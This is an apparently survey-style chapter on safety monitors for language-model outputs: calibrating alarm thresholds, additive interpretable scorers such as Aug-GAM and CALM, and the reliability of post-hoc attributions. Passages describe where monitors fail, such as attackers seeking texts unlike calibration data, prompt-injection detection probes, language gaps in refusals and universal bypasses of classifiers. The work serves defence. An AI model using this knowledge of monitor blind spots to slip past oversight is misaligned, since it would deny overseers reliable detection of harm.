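An opaque score can still come with a statistical limit on errors. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that receives a safety score after each step of a model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, they use outputs already labelled safe or unsafe. Raising λ can only increase the number of false alarms. If k of the n safe outputs would set off an alarm, they choose the highest λ for which

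(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next safe output will also cause a false alarm. With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms among them.

This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn, but an unlucky set could still produce a threshold that is too lax. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method, which keeps an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate below ε. The developer can then be, say, 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, but the threshold is more cautious and the method usually needs more data.

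Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the minimum number of safe texts needed to set a monitor's threshold. Suppose we set the threshold at the most suspicious score among m independent safe texts. The monitor will exceed a 5% limit on false alarms only if all m texts missed the most suspicious-looking 5% of safe texts, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. That probability drops below 5% when m reaches 59. For a 0.1% limit on false alarms, the same calculation gives 2,995 texts.

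Safe texts are easy to collect. To limit missed harm to 5% in the same way, a developer would need 59 harmful texts. If only 100 outputs in a million are harmful, finding that many by random sampling would require labelling about 590,000 outputs. Developers therefore tend to use synthetic or deliberately provoked examples, which may differ from the harmful texts that occur when the monitor is in use.

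Guarantees about a monitor's error rates assume that the calibration data are correctly labeled and come from the same distribution as later outputs. A limit on false alarms may hold fairly well, since harmless users have no reason to set off the monitor, but a limit on missed harm is less reliable because attackers look for texts unlike those in the calibration set.

Even the false alarm rate can change on new cases. Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Gao treats this sample as too small, having set a minimum of 40 harmful cases in advance. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A monitor with a 5% false alarm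 rate per check that checks a safe task ten times has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent.

A guarantee on false alarms also doesn't make a monitor good at finding harm. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on harmful text, the false alarm rate stayed within its limit on both datasets. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs on one dataset, using a classifier fine-tuned for it, but fewer than 80% on the other, using the general-purpose safety model Llama Guard. These tests show that developers can limit a monitor's false alarms without being able to read its rule. The same calibration works for an additive monitor's score, though, so it isn't a reason to prefer an opaque one.

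### Cases that nobody thought to test

Supporters of readable monitors can reply that tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Earlier studies, for example, had found that chat models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages such as Swahili and Bengali, a weakness that a developer who tested only in English would have missed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put 315 harmful requests to 61 configurations of chat models in ten languages, ten times each. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

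Zhang and colleagues measured how often chat models refuse, not how well separate monitors work, but a monitor built from a language model could have similar gaps. Their results partly support the reply, because good results in one language don't guarantee good results in another. But the pattern was the opposite of what many researchers expected, and finding it took measurement. Tests in some languages also help predict results in others. When the team left one language out and used the rest to predict which answers in it would be safe, their statistical model still had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.940 in their main test.

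Reading a monitor's word list is better suited to finding terms with the wrong weight, such as "insulin", than terms that are absent. A reader would immediately see that an English monitor has no Swahili words, but most gaps are harder to see. To notice that a list of thousands of phrases includes "double the dose" but not "take two at once", a reader has to think of the missing phrase, just as a tester would.

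Paying people to attack a monitor reveals some, but not all, of the cases that its developers didn't think of. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that paid attackers found no universal method of defeating an earlier version of Anthropic's system, which used two language models and no probe. Experts outside the paid programme did find such methods, using automated tools and considerable effort.

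Developers may need only a few examples of a new kind of failure to train a monitor to catch it. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognise spam from one to ten spam emails. For the best probes, using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equal number of legitimate and spam emails raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by about 9 percentage points on average. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so subtler kinds of harm may require more examples. Retraining also changes the monitor's scores, so the developer has to recalibrate the threshold on texts not used in training.

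## The case for adding up scores that a language model gives to pieces of text

A probe can learn to detect a new kind of failure from a handful of examples because the language model's representations already encode a great deal about what texts mean. A monitor that counts words starts without this information, so it may learn to flag "double the dose" and still give no weight to "take two at once". Some researchers therefore use a language model to produce the scores that are added up. They cut a text into pieces, have the model score each piece separately, and sum the scores, so a reviewer can still see exactly how much each piece contributed. (Others add up scores for named concepts, but then someone must also check whether the names describe what the scores measure.) The pieces can be phrases, sentences or whole sections, and their size largely determines what a reviewer can learn from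 the scores.

### One stored number per phrase

Aug-GAM is an early method of this kind, designed for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Singh, Askari and colleagues described it in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022). They first called it Emb-GAM, and later renamed it Aug-Linear in the journal version, *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023).

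They wanted to overcome a shortage of data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and most of those that occur are rare. In one of their datasets, made up of sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data appeared only once. A linear model with a separate weight for each phrase has almost no data for learning most of those weights, and none for phrases missing from the training data.

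Aug-GAM first lists all the n-grams in each training text, up to a length that the researchers choose by testing. It then feeds each n-gram to a language model by itself, without the rest of the text. The language model turns the n-gram into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length that represents its meaning. Singh and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018 whose embeddings have 768 numbers. Next, Aug-GAM adds up the embeddings of all the n-grams in a text. Finally, it fits an ordinary logistic regression to these sums, with one weight for each of the 768 positions. If φ(xᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th n-gram and w is the list of weights, the model is

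g(E[y]) = b + w · (φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + …) = b + w · φ(x₁) + w · φ(x₂) + …

The two forms are equal because multiplying a sum by w gives the same result as multiplying each term by w and then adding. So each n-gram contributes one number, cᵢ = w · φ(xᵢ), which is the same in every text. After training, a developer can compute this number once for every n-gram and store the results in a list. A new text can then be scored by looking up the numbers for its n-grams and adding them, without running the language model.

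Training fits only 768 weights and a constant, however many phrases there are. The coefficients of two n-grams differ by w · (φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)), which is small when their embeddings are close, so evidence about one phrase also changes the coefficients of phrases with similar meanings. Singh and colleagues compared the coefficients with people's sentiment ratings of phrases from film reviews. For one- and two-word phrases, the rank correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for a model that counted phrases. The same Aug-GAM, trained only on phrases of up to two words, also produced coefficients for three-word phrases, which had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings. A phrase-counting model trained directly on three-word phrases reached only 0.49.

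The method also handles some negations. In the film-review model, "not" and "bad" each have a negative coefficient, but "not bad" has a positive one. A monitor built this way could give "never double the dose" its own negative coefficient to offset the +1.9 for "double the dose". But the reader has to add up overlapping entries, since a text containing "not bad" also contains "not" and "bad".

### How much accuracy the stored list recovers

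Singh and colleagues compared Aug-GAM with a linear model over TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted so that common words count for less, and with BERT fine-tuned on each task. The table shows the percentage of test texts that each model classified correctly. The second column is for a version of Aug-GAM that took its embeddings from BERT before fine-tuning.

| Dataset | TF-IDF | Aug-GAM, plain BERT | Aug-GAM, fine-tuned BERT | Fine-tuned BERT alone |
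|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 84.9 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.9 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 83.4 | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.2 | 67.1 | 89.5 | 93.6 |
| Average | 83.4 | 78.0 | 87.7 | 92.9 |

On average, Aug-GAM closes a little under half of the gap between the word counts and BERT. The remaining gap is still large when measured in errors. On financial news, Aug-GAM misclassifies 7.2% of sentences and BERT 2.0%. On the tweets, Aug-GAM hardly improves on TF-IDF, probably because most emotions can be identified from single words.

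The second column shows that much of the gain depends on fine-tuning. With plain BERT, the average falls below that of TF-IDF. Fine-tuned BERT had already learned the task from labelled examples before it supplied the embeddings, so Aug-GAM was partly copying a trained classifier into a list of scores. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, is a partial exception, since it did better without fine-tuning on three of the four datasets. Still, a developer who wants such a monitor should expect to train an opaque classifier first, which requires labelled examples of the harm.

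Aug-GAM also had a much higher average accuracy than GPT-3 and GPT-J, but this comparison is of little use today because both models are long outdated and were only given a prompt.

Singh and colleagues found one task on which the additive model, Aug-GAM, beat BERT. On average, it better predicted activity in small regions of one person's brain while that person listened to stories. But two of the regions seemed to respond when a word such as "me" or "you" occurred together with "says", wherever the words appeared. An n-gram can't represent this unless the words are close together, and a decision tree that tested for one word and then the other predicted activity in these regions better.

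Later work also uses a language model only in training. In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (2026), for example, a language model writes training examples for a Tsetlin machine, a classifier that learns readable logical clauses about which words a text contains. The trained classifier approached the accuracy of leading transformer models on sentiment, topic and biomedical texts, and it needed no language model or embeddings when classifying.

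### Sending only the uncertain cases to an opaque model

A developer can recover most of the lost accuracy by using both kinds of model. Singh and colleagues let Aug-GAM classify a text when its top probability was above some threshold, and passed the other texts to fine-tuned BERT. When Aug-GAM handled half of the texts, accuracy was on average about half a percentage point (0.0053) lower than when BERT handled all of them. The loss would have been about 2.6 points if Aug-GAM's extra errors had been spread evenly over easy and hard texts. It was smaller because Aug-GAM's top probability was usually lower on texts it was likely to misclassify.

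This arrangement resembles the cascades in Google's and Anthropic's monitors, except that the low-compute first stage is readable. The company gets an exact account of every decision the first stage makes, but not of the difficult decisions left to later stages, which are probably the ones reviewers most want explained.

When harmful texts are rare, a first stage can be highly accurate and still clear all of them, so that the opaque model never receives them. The developer would need to choose the first stage's threshold based on how many harmful texts it clears.

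Choosing a threshold by trial on a labelled sample is risky. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied two models that pick among options supplied by the user, and looked for thresholds that would guarantee a given accuracy on the cases the models decided alone. When the threshold was simply one at which the accepted cases in the sample reached the target, the guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations. With a method called Learn then Test, which adds a margin for chance variation in the sample, it held in all 190. For one of the models, however, a guarantee of 95% accuracy based on English text, even with a safety margin, held in only 8 of 51 other locales, and ordinary typing errors were enough to break a guarantee based on clean text.

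### Why the language model must read each piece alone

Running the language model once over the whole text and adding up a score for each token would take less computation and might be more accurate. But a language model's internal state at one word contains information about the other words, so the score at "dose" could depend on a "never" ten words earlier. Deleting "never" would then change the contribution of "dose", and the reader could no longer attribute that contribution to "dose" alone.

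Brom tested a design like this on short commands to a voice assistant, and accuracy fell from about 97% to between 59% and 75%, depending on the language and the training run. A word's score had almost no correlation (0.024) with the average effect of adding that word to the text. Typically, 69% of the total evidence came from markers that the software inserts around the text, not from words. Brom calls such a model additive in positions rather than in words.

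The model fitted even its training data badly, so its loss of about 30 points isn't a reliable estimate of how much additivity reduces performance in general. A milder version, which could also use the original, non-additive scores at a penalty, lost about 4 points, but 58% of the evidence still lay outside the words. Aug-GAM avoids this problem by embedding every n-gram separately, but this means it can't use the surrounding context.

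### Scoring whole sections

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, keep more of the context by using much larger pieces. Their method, CALM, is meant for documents with named parts, such as the "Present Illness" and "Allergies" sections of a hospital admission note. A language model reads each section xᵢ separately and turns it into an embedding hᵢ. A small linear layer then converts hᵢ into a list ℓᵢ with one score for each class. CALM averages these lists over the M sections and adds a constant:

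z = b + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_M) / M

The class with the highest total in z gets the highest probability. With two classes, the probabilities depend on the difference between the two totals, which corresponds to the single score in the earlier examples. All sections share one language model, but each has its own linear layer, so the same words can count differently under "Medical History" and "Present Illness". Splitting the document can also save compute, because the computation a language model needs for attention grows with the square of the text's length. With M sections of equal length, CALM would in theory need only 1/M of that computation.

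K and colleagues tested CALM on three tasks that required predicting which intensive-care patients would die. They measured performance by AUC-PR, which averages the share of alarms that are correct as the share of deaths caught varies. AUC-PR is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when the event is rare. Random guessing scores about the share of patients who die, which was 10% in the first two tasks and 3% in the third. For each task, the table shows the largest model tested or one of the largest.

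| Task | Pieces | Language model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-III notes) | 8 sections | Qwen3-8B | 0.532 | 0.496 |
| Death in hospital (same notes, rewritten) | 50 questions and answers | Qwen3-8B | 0.467 | 0.451 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge (LCD benchmark) | 22 sections | Gemma-3-4B | 0.267 | 0.276 |

The loss is clearest on the MIMIC-III notes, where CALM did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with all seven language models, by about 0.03 on average. On the LCD benchmark, CALM did slightly better with all four models tested. The LCD results are weaker evidence that additivity does not reduce performance, because the differences were 0.011 or less and only 261 of the 7,568 test patients died. The discharge notes were also so long that fine-tuning the larger models was difficult, so the comparison did not include an opaque 8B model.

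### Pairs of sections and lessons from an opaque teacher

CALM can't represent a case in which two sections matter only together, such as a laboratory value that is normal for a young patient and worrying for an old one. K and colleagues therefore tried a pairwise version, CALM². For each pair of sections, it combines their two embeddings into a further score ℓᵢⱼ, and the total becomes

z = (1 − β) × (average of all ℓᵢ) + β × (average of all ℓᵢⱼ)

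The number β, which the researchers set in advance, determines how much weight the pairs get. For each pair, CALM² compresses the two sections' embeddings to 8 or 16 numbers each, multiplies the two lists position by position, and takes a weighted sum of the products. This adds less computation than running the language model on the two sections together would.

K and colleagues report that CALM² outperforms CALM, but their results on the MIMIC-III notes are mixed. They tried five language models with four settings each, and CALM² beat CALM in 10 of the 20 cases. With Qwen3-8B, the best setting raised AUC-PR from 0.496 to 0.504 and the worst lowered it to 0.482. With Phi-3.5, no setting beat CALM's AUC-PR of 0.482.

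Distillation worked better. In CALM-Distill, an opaque model with ordinary fine-tuning acts as a teacher. CALM learns partly from the true outcomes and partly from the teacher's probabilities, by minimising

loss = (1 − α) × (error on the true outcomes) + α × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the outcomes alone, because they also show which patients were borderline. This version beat CALM in 14 of 15 cases. With Qwen3-8B it reached 0.517, more than half the way from CALM's 0.496 to the teacher's 0.532. With Gemma-3-4B its best setting (0.524) passed the teacher (0.510). The finished model has the same structure as before, so its contributions are just as exact.

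Copying the teacher's internal weights, however, hurt performance. CALM with Qwen3-8B reached only 0.408 when it started training from the language model inside the fine-tuned classifier. Perhaps that model had learned to interpret each section using the others, which helps little when it receives each section alone.

### What a reviewer can read in each model

Aug-GAM's rule is a fixed list of coefficients, so a reviewer can look up any phrase before the monitor goes into use and replace a bad coefficient. But the list is long. In the tweet dataset, 16,000 short texts contain about 323,000 different phrases of one to three words, and nobody will read them all. The list can often be shortened. For models with phrases of up to four words, Singh and colleagues found that deleting the smallest half of the coefficients improved accuracy on two datasets.

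The list also has no entry for phrases that did not occur in training. A developer can let the monitor ignore them, but then it may miss "take two at once". Or the developer can keep running the language model to compute a coefficient for each new phrase. This should catch more rewordings, but the monitor will then use coefficients that nobody could inspect beforehand.

CALM shows how much each section counted, but not why. In the MIMIC-III model, "Present Illness" and "Allergies" influenced the predictions most. A doctor would expect the first, but the second is surprising. A reviewer can see from the contributions that something about the allergies section deserves attention, but not whether the model reacts to particular drugs, the length of the list, or the habits of whoever filled it in. Because each section's score comes from a neural network with billions of parameters, the reviewer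 has to edit the section and run the model again, or apply a post-hoc explanation to it, to find out more.

For a GAM over numbers, a reader can see each whole curve. CALM's inputs are texts, so there is no curve to draw, and K and colleagues plot the scores of a few common answers instead. Even these plots exposed a fault in the model, which gave patients different risks depending on whether their answer was "Room air" or "Room air (RA)", though the two mean the same thing.

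CALM also doesn't offer the kind of repair that the pneumonia researchers valued. K and colleagues acknowledge that it has no mechanism for correcting the model's behaviour. A hospital could remove the whole contribution of "Allergies" or retrain the model, but it couldn't correct only the part of the rule that was wrong.

### How large a piece should be

Larger pieces split fewer combinations of words. When each piece is a single word, the model is a readable list that ignores context. Treating the whole text as one piece leaves only one term in the sum, which makes the model an ordinary opaque classifier.

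*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) proves that sums over single features must make errors when features work together. For example, suppose a text deserves a score of 1 if it contains two phrases and 0 otherwise. If the phrases contribute a₁ and a₂, the error is |a₁| for a text with only the first phrase, |a₂| for a text with only the second, and |1 − a₁ − a₂| for a text with both. These three errors add up to at least 1, whatever values we choose for a₁ and a₂. The errors disappear if we group both phrases into one piece that contributes 1 only when the whole piece is present.

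You and colleagues generalise this to any score that is a sum of m products of features, for which m well-chosen groups are enough. They also calculate that the unavoidable error of single-feature sums, added up over all possible subsets of the features, grows exponentially with the number of features. This growth is less alarming than it sounds, because the number of subsets doubles with every new feature.

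The groups have to match the combinations of tokens that matter, which nobody knows in advance. In You and colleagues' system, a neural network chooses up to 20 groups for each text, and each group contains a fifth of the text's tokens. An existing model such as BERT scores each group alone, and another network sets the weight of each score. On MultiRC, a reading test whose questions require information from several sentences, the system got 36.6% of the cases wrong, compared with 31.8% for BERT. The groups' contributions add up exactly to the system's output for each text, but the networks that choose the groups and weights use the whole text as input. The same group can therefore contribute a lot in one text and little in another, so no fixed list of groups and their contributions describes the system's rule.

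K and colleagues tested two versions of the MIMIC-III notes, one divided into eight sections and one rewritten by another language model as answers to 50 questions. This allows a rough comparison of large and small pieces. A contribution from the answer to "What is the patient's age?" is much easier to understand than one from a whole section. But with Qwen3-8B, CALM's score fell from 0.496 on the sections to 0.451 on the answers. Additivity can't explain most of this drop, because the score for ordinary fine-tuning fell even further, from 0.532 to 0.467. The rewriting seems to have lost information that helped predict who would die.

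### A chatbot's answer, sentence by sentence

The published tests of CALM are clinical, so this section can only illustrate its use on a chatbot's answers with invented examples and scores. Sentences are the natural pieces to score, but unlike the sections of an admission note, they have no fixed slots. The fifth sentence of one answer doesn't correspond to the fifth sentence of another, so all sentences would share one linear layer.

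Such a monitor would handle "Never double the dose" well, because the language model scores the whole sentence at once. A reviewer would see a score next to each sentence and could go straight to the worst one. The language model couldn't identify what "it" refers to in "Take it all at once," though, unless the developer also included the user's question or the previous sentence in the input.

Averaging makes a dangerous sentence count for less in a longer answer. Suppose the constant is −2, a dangerous sentence scores +8 and every harmless sentence scores −0.5. In an answer with one dangerous and one harmless sentence, the average is 3.75. Adding the constant gives 1.75, which is a probability of 0.85. In an answer of 20 sentences with the same dangerous sentence, the average is about −0.08 and the probability falls to 0.11. Summing the scores instead of averaging them wouldn't help here,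 because the 19 harmless sentences add up to −9.5, which outweighs the +8.

Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, avoid this dilution by scoring overlapping excerpts of a long text separately. In the model's basic form, the highest excerpt score for each class becomes the score for the whole text. They trained it to predict which trigger warnings a story needs, such as violence or racism, using only labels for entire stories. It slightly outperformed the best earlier system (0.37 against 0.352 in F1 averaged over the warnings). It could also judge single passages, with an average accuracy of 71% over seven warnings. The size of the pieces also mattered here, as excerpts of 256 tokens worked better than excerpts of 128 on a set of newsgroup messages. The result is no longer a sum, but it is easy to review because one excerpt accounts for each class's score. Cadigan and colleagues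 designed the method for tasks where one or a few passages are enough to justify the label, a property they call signal locality.

Some harmful answers don't have this property. For example, a chatbot might tell a user with diabetes what a blood-sugar reading means and then what to do about it.

| | "Take your insulin now." | "Eat something sugary now." |
|---|---|---|
| "Your blood sugar is very low." | Dangerous | Right |
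| "Your blood sugar is very high." | Right | Dangerous |

Each of the four sentences appears in one right answer and one dangerous answer. If a monitor gives every sentence a fixed score and adds or averages the scores within each answer, the two dangerous answers have the same combined score as the two right answers, because both pairs contain the same four sentences. So if both dangerous answers score above the alarm threshold, at least one right answer must too. The monitor therefore gets at least one of the four answers wrong, however good the language model that scores the sentences is. Using only the highest sentence score in each answer doesn't help either, because the highest-scoring of the four sentences appears in one right answer and one dangerous answer, which then get the same score.

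The developer could score neighbouring sentences together. That would solve this example, but not one where the reading comes at the start of a long answer and the advice at the end. A pairwise term would cover both cases, and a reviewer could understand an alarm that pointed to two sentences. But an answer of 20 sentences has 190 pairs. If the monitor averaged their scores as CALM² does, with β at 0.5, a dangerous pair would contribute only about 0.3% of its score to the total, so the monitor would probably have to use the highest pair score instead.

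Some evidence suggests that pairs would capture most of what determines a short text's score. Brom deleted words or short spans from voice commands in every possible combination and recorded how an opaque model's score changed. A formula with one term for each piece and one for each pair typically accounted for 86% to 93% of the variation. However, these commands had at most eight pieces, and Brom fitted the formula to each command separately, which is much easier than learning one set of pair scores that works for every text.

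## Whether post-hoc explanations track what drives a neural network

The case for additive monitors assumes that post-hoc explanations often misdescribe the network. Rudin's argument doesn't establish how often this happens with explanations of a single alarm, which are what a reviewer usually sees. Experiments are the main way to find out whether those explanations identify the words that triggered a neural monitor.

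### When either of two phrases is enough

Suppose a neural monitor has learned to flag a text as dangerous if it contains "double the dose" or "take two at once". Let a be 1 if the first phrase occurs and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for the second. The monitor's score is min(1, a + b), so a text with either phrase or both scores 1.

The gradient is zero for both phrases because a + b is 2, and a tiny change can't bring it below 1. Deleting either phrase alone leaves the score at 1. Someone who relied on these two methods would conclude that neither phrase mattered, but deleting both lowers the score to 0.

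Methods that average over several altered inputs do better. Integrated gradients raises a and b together from 0 to 1. The score climbs until both reach ½ and then stays flat, so each phrase gets ½. SHAP adds the phrases in each possible order, crediting the first with 1 and the second with 0, so each phrase again averages ½. LIME also gives ½ if it weights the four possible texts equally. These credits correctly show that both phrases are relevant, but they don't show what would happen if a user deleted one. The table compares this monitor with one that scores a × b and so raises an alarm only when both phrases occur.

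| Method, applied to a text with both phrases | Either phrase is enough | Both phrases are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each phrase | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in score when one phrase is deleted | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each phrase | ½ | ½ |
| SHAP for each phrase | ½ | ½ |
| LIME for each phrase | ½ | ½ |

The last three rows don't distinguish these monitors, even though deleting one phrase stops the second from flagging the text and has no effect on the first. The first two rows do distinguish them, but they make both phrases look irrelevant to the first monitor. Understanding that monitor also requires its score for the text with both phrases deleted. An additive monitor with one term per phrase avoids this problem only because it can't compute the score of either monitor.

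### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging saliency methods by eye can be misleading. Researchers had once largely done this, trusting a map if it highlighted the object in the picture. The team replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change when those weights are replaced.

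Maps made from plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which discard negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a neural network. In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels so the networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit.

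Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when they included whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies its averaged gradients by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map regardless of what the network does. A text monitor that highlighted words by the size of their scores, without showing whether each word raised or lowered the monitor's overall score, could hide the same failure.

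Later work weakened the case against the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the task. Nobody knows what the correct map would be for an ordinary photograph, so a failure there is hard to interpret. Both studies used images, so they are only indirect evidence about text.

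*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to a language model. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 study gave BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe trained on them predicted this with some success.

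A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so the probe can probably learn which words go with praise. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network had worked out the sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes also running every explanation method on a randomised copy of the network, and counting only what the trained network adds.

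This control is easy to run, but several incompatible explanations may still fit a trained network equally well. Sometimes the researcher has too little data to choose between them. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, as either phrase was in the first example. More data of the same kind won't help in those cases, so the researcher has to intervene in more ways, for instance by deleting phrases in pairs.

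### The dispute about attention

Attention weights seem to explain a network's predictions because the network computes and uses them itself. If they do, words with high attention should also score high on other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, here in both directions.

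Neither expectation held reliably. On film reviews, attention's rank correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, and its correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. On posts from two sports newsgroups, all these correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. In one negative review, the largest attention weight was on "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights that emphasized "was" instead, and with the rest of the network unchanged, the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the attention weights for this review typically moved the prediction by only 0.006.

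Attention agreed much more closely with gradients in a simpler network, which processes each word separately and then takes an average weighted by attention. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.65. The likely reason for the difference is that a recurrent network's internal numbers at "was" already contain information about "waste", so it can use "waste" while attending to "was". The simpler network was about as accurate at classifying texts, but much worse at answering questions. As with Aug-GAM, it is easier to assign importance to words when the model reads each one alone.

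Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the second experiment was unfair because Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, and a network might never produce the substitute weights by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to reach similar predictions with different attention. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accepted the first experiment and concluded only that earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention, which is much weaker than showing that attention is faithful.

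The first experiment also has a weakness, because gradients and deletions are imperfect measures. When either of two phrases is enough for the decision, both measures give zero. Attention that picked out the two phrases would disagree with these measures and be more informative. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a more direct test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the decision flipped. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient worked better than ranking them by attention alone. So attention seems to contain some information about what matters, but a reviewer needs other evidence as well. Current monitors are usually transformers with many layers of attention, and the correlations found for small recurrent networks may not hold for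 them.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Experiments can't show whether a better attribution method would solve these problems, but mathematical proofs can set limits on what such methods can do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves such a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for some baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

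A model with one feature shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose x measures how strongly a text urges its reader to act, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a text has x = 0.5. Three monitors all score 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 0.5. The first monitor's score rises steadily across the whole range. The second's reaches 1 at x = 0.4 and stays there. The third's climbs to 2 at x = 0.25 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 0.5. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give x an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in every case. Making the text slightly more urgent would raise the first monitor's score, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's, but the attribution doesn't distinguish these cases. SHAP's baseline is the average output, which can also be changed by bending the curve far from the text in question.

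The theorem generalises this example to any yes-or-no question about how the model responds when a feature changes near the given input, and to any rule that answers it from the attributions. The rule has one success rate for the worst-case model whose true answer is "yes" and another for the worst-case model whose true answer is "no". These two rates add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves.

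The result applies only if the class of possible models is rich enough to include curves with bends like those above, a condition that neural networks easily meet but linear models don't. Because the result concerns the worst case, it proves that the class contains misleading models, but not that a monitor trained on real text is one of them. It also assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take many values, so it bears more directly on integrated gradients, which vary the numbers that represent each word, than on SHAP values for words that are either present or absent. The accompanying experiments used tables and images rather than text.

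A contribution in an additive model with curved functions has the same ambiguity, since a value of 1 doesn't show whether more of the feature would raise the score. The reader can find out by looking at the curve. For an opaque model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs altered to answer it. This can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

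*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a limit that applies to readable models as much as to post-hoc methods. It gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair. For example, if "insulin" and "glucose" usually occur together, one monitor may rely more on the first word and an equally accurate one more on the second. A faithful ranking must then differ between the two monitors, so it cannot be stable. Retraining an additive monitor could swap the weights of these words in the same way.

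*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many attribution methods give importance to suppressors, variables with no statistical relation to the outcome. For example, one feature might count dosage terms in a whole conversation and another only those in the user's question. If danger depends only on the terms in the answer, the best score subtracts the question count from the conversation count. The question count then gets a negative weight even if it is unrelated to danger. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all report this importance, but so do the weights of a linear model, and it correctly describes the model.

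### Attribution methods tested on text

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested six attribution methods for bias on random data. They generated short texts of 20 symbols, such as random sequences of commas and full stops, and assigned the labels at random. They then fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT on these texts ten times each and recorded which symbol each method ranked first. Because there was no pattern to learn, the top-ranked symbols should have been spread evenly over all positions and kinds of symbol.

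The table shows how unevenly the results were spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The position figures come from the texts of commas and full stops, and the symbol figures come from texts in which each punctuation mark occurs exactly once.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Symbol, BERT | Symbol, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
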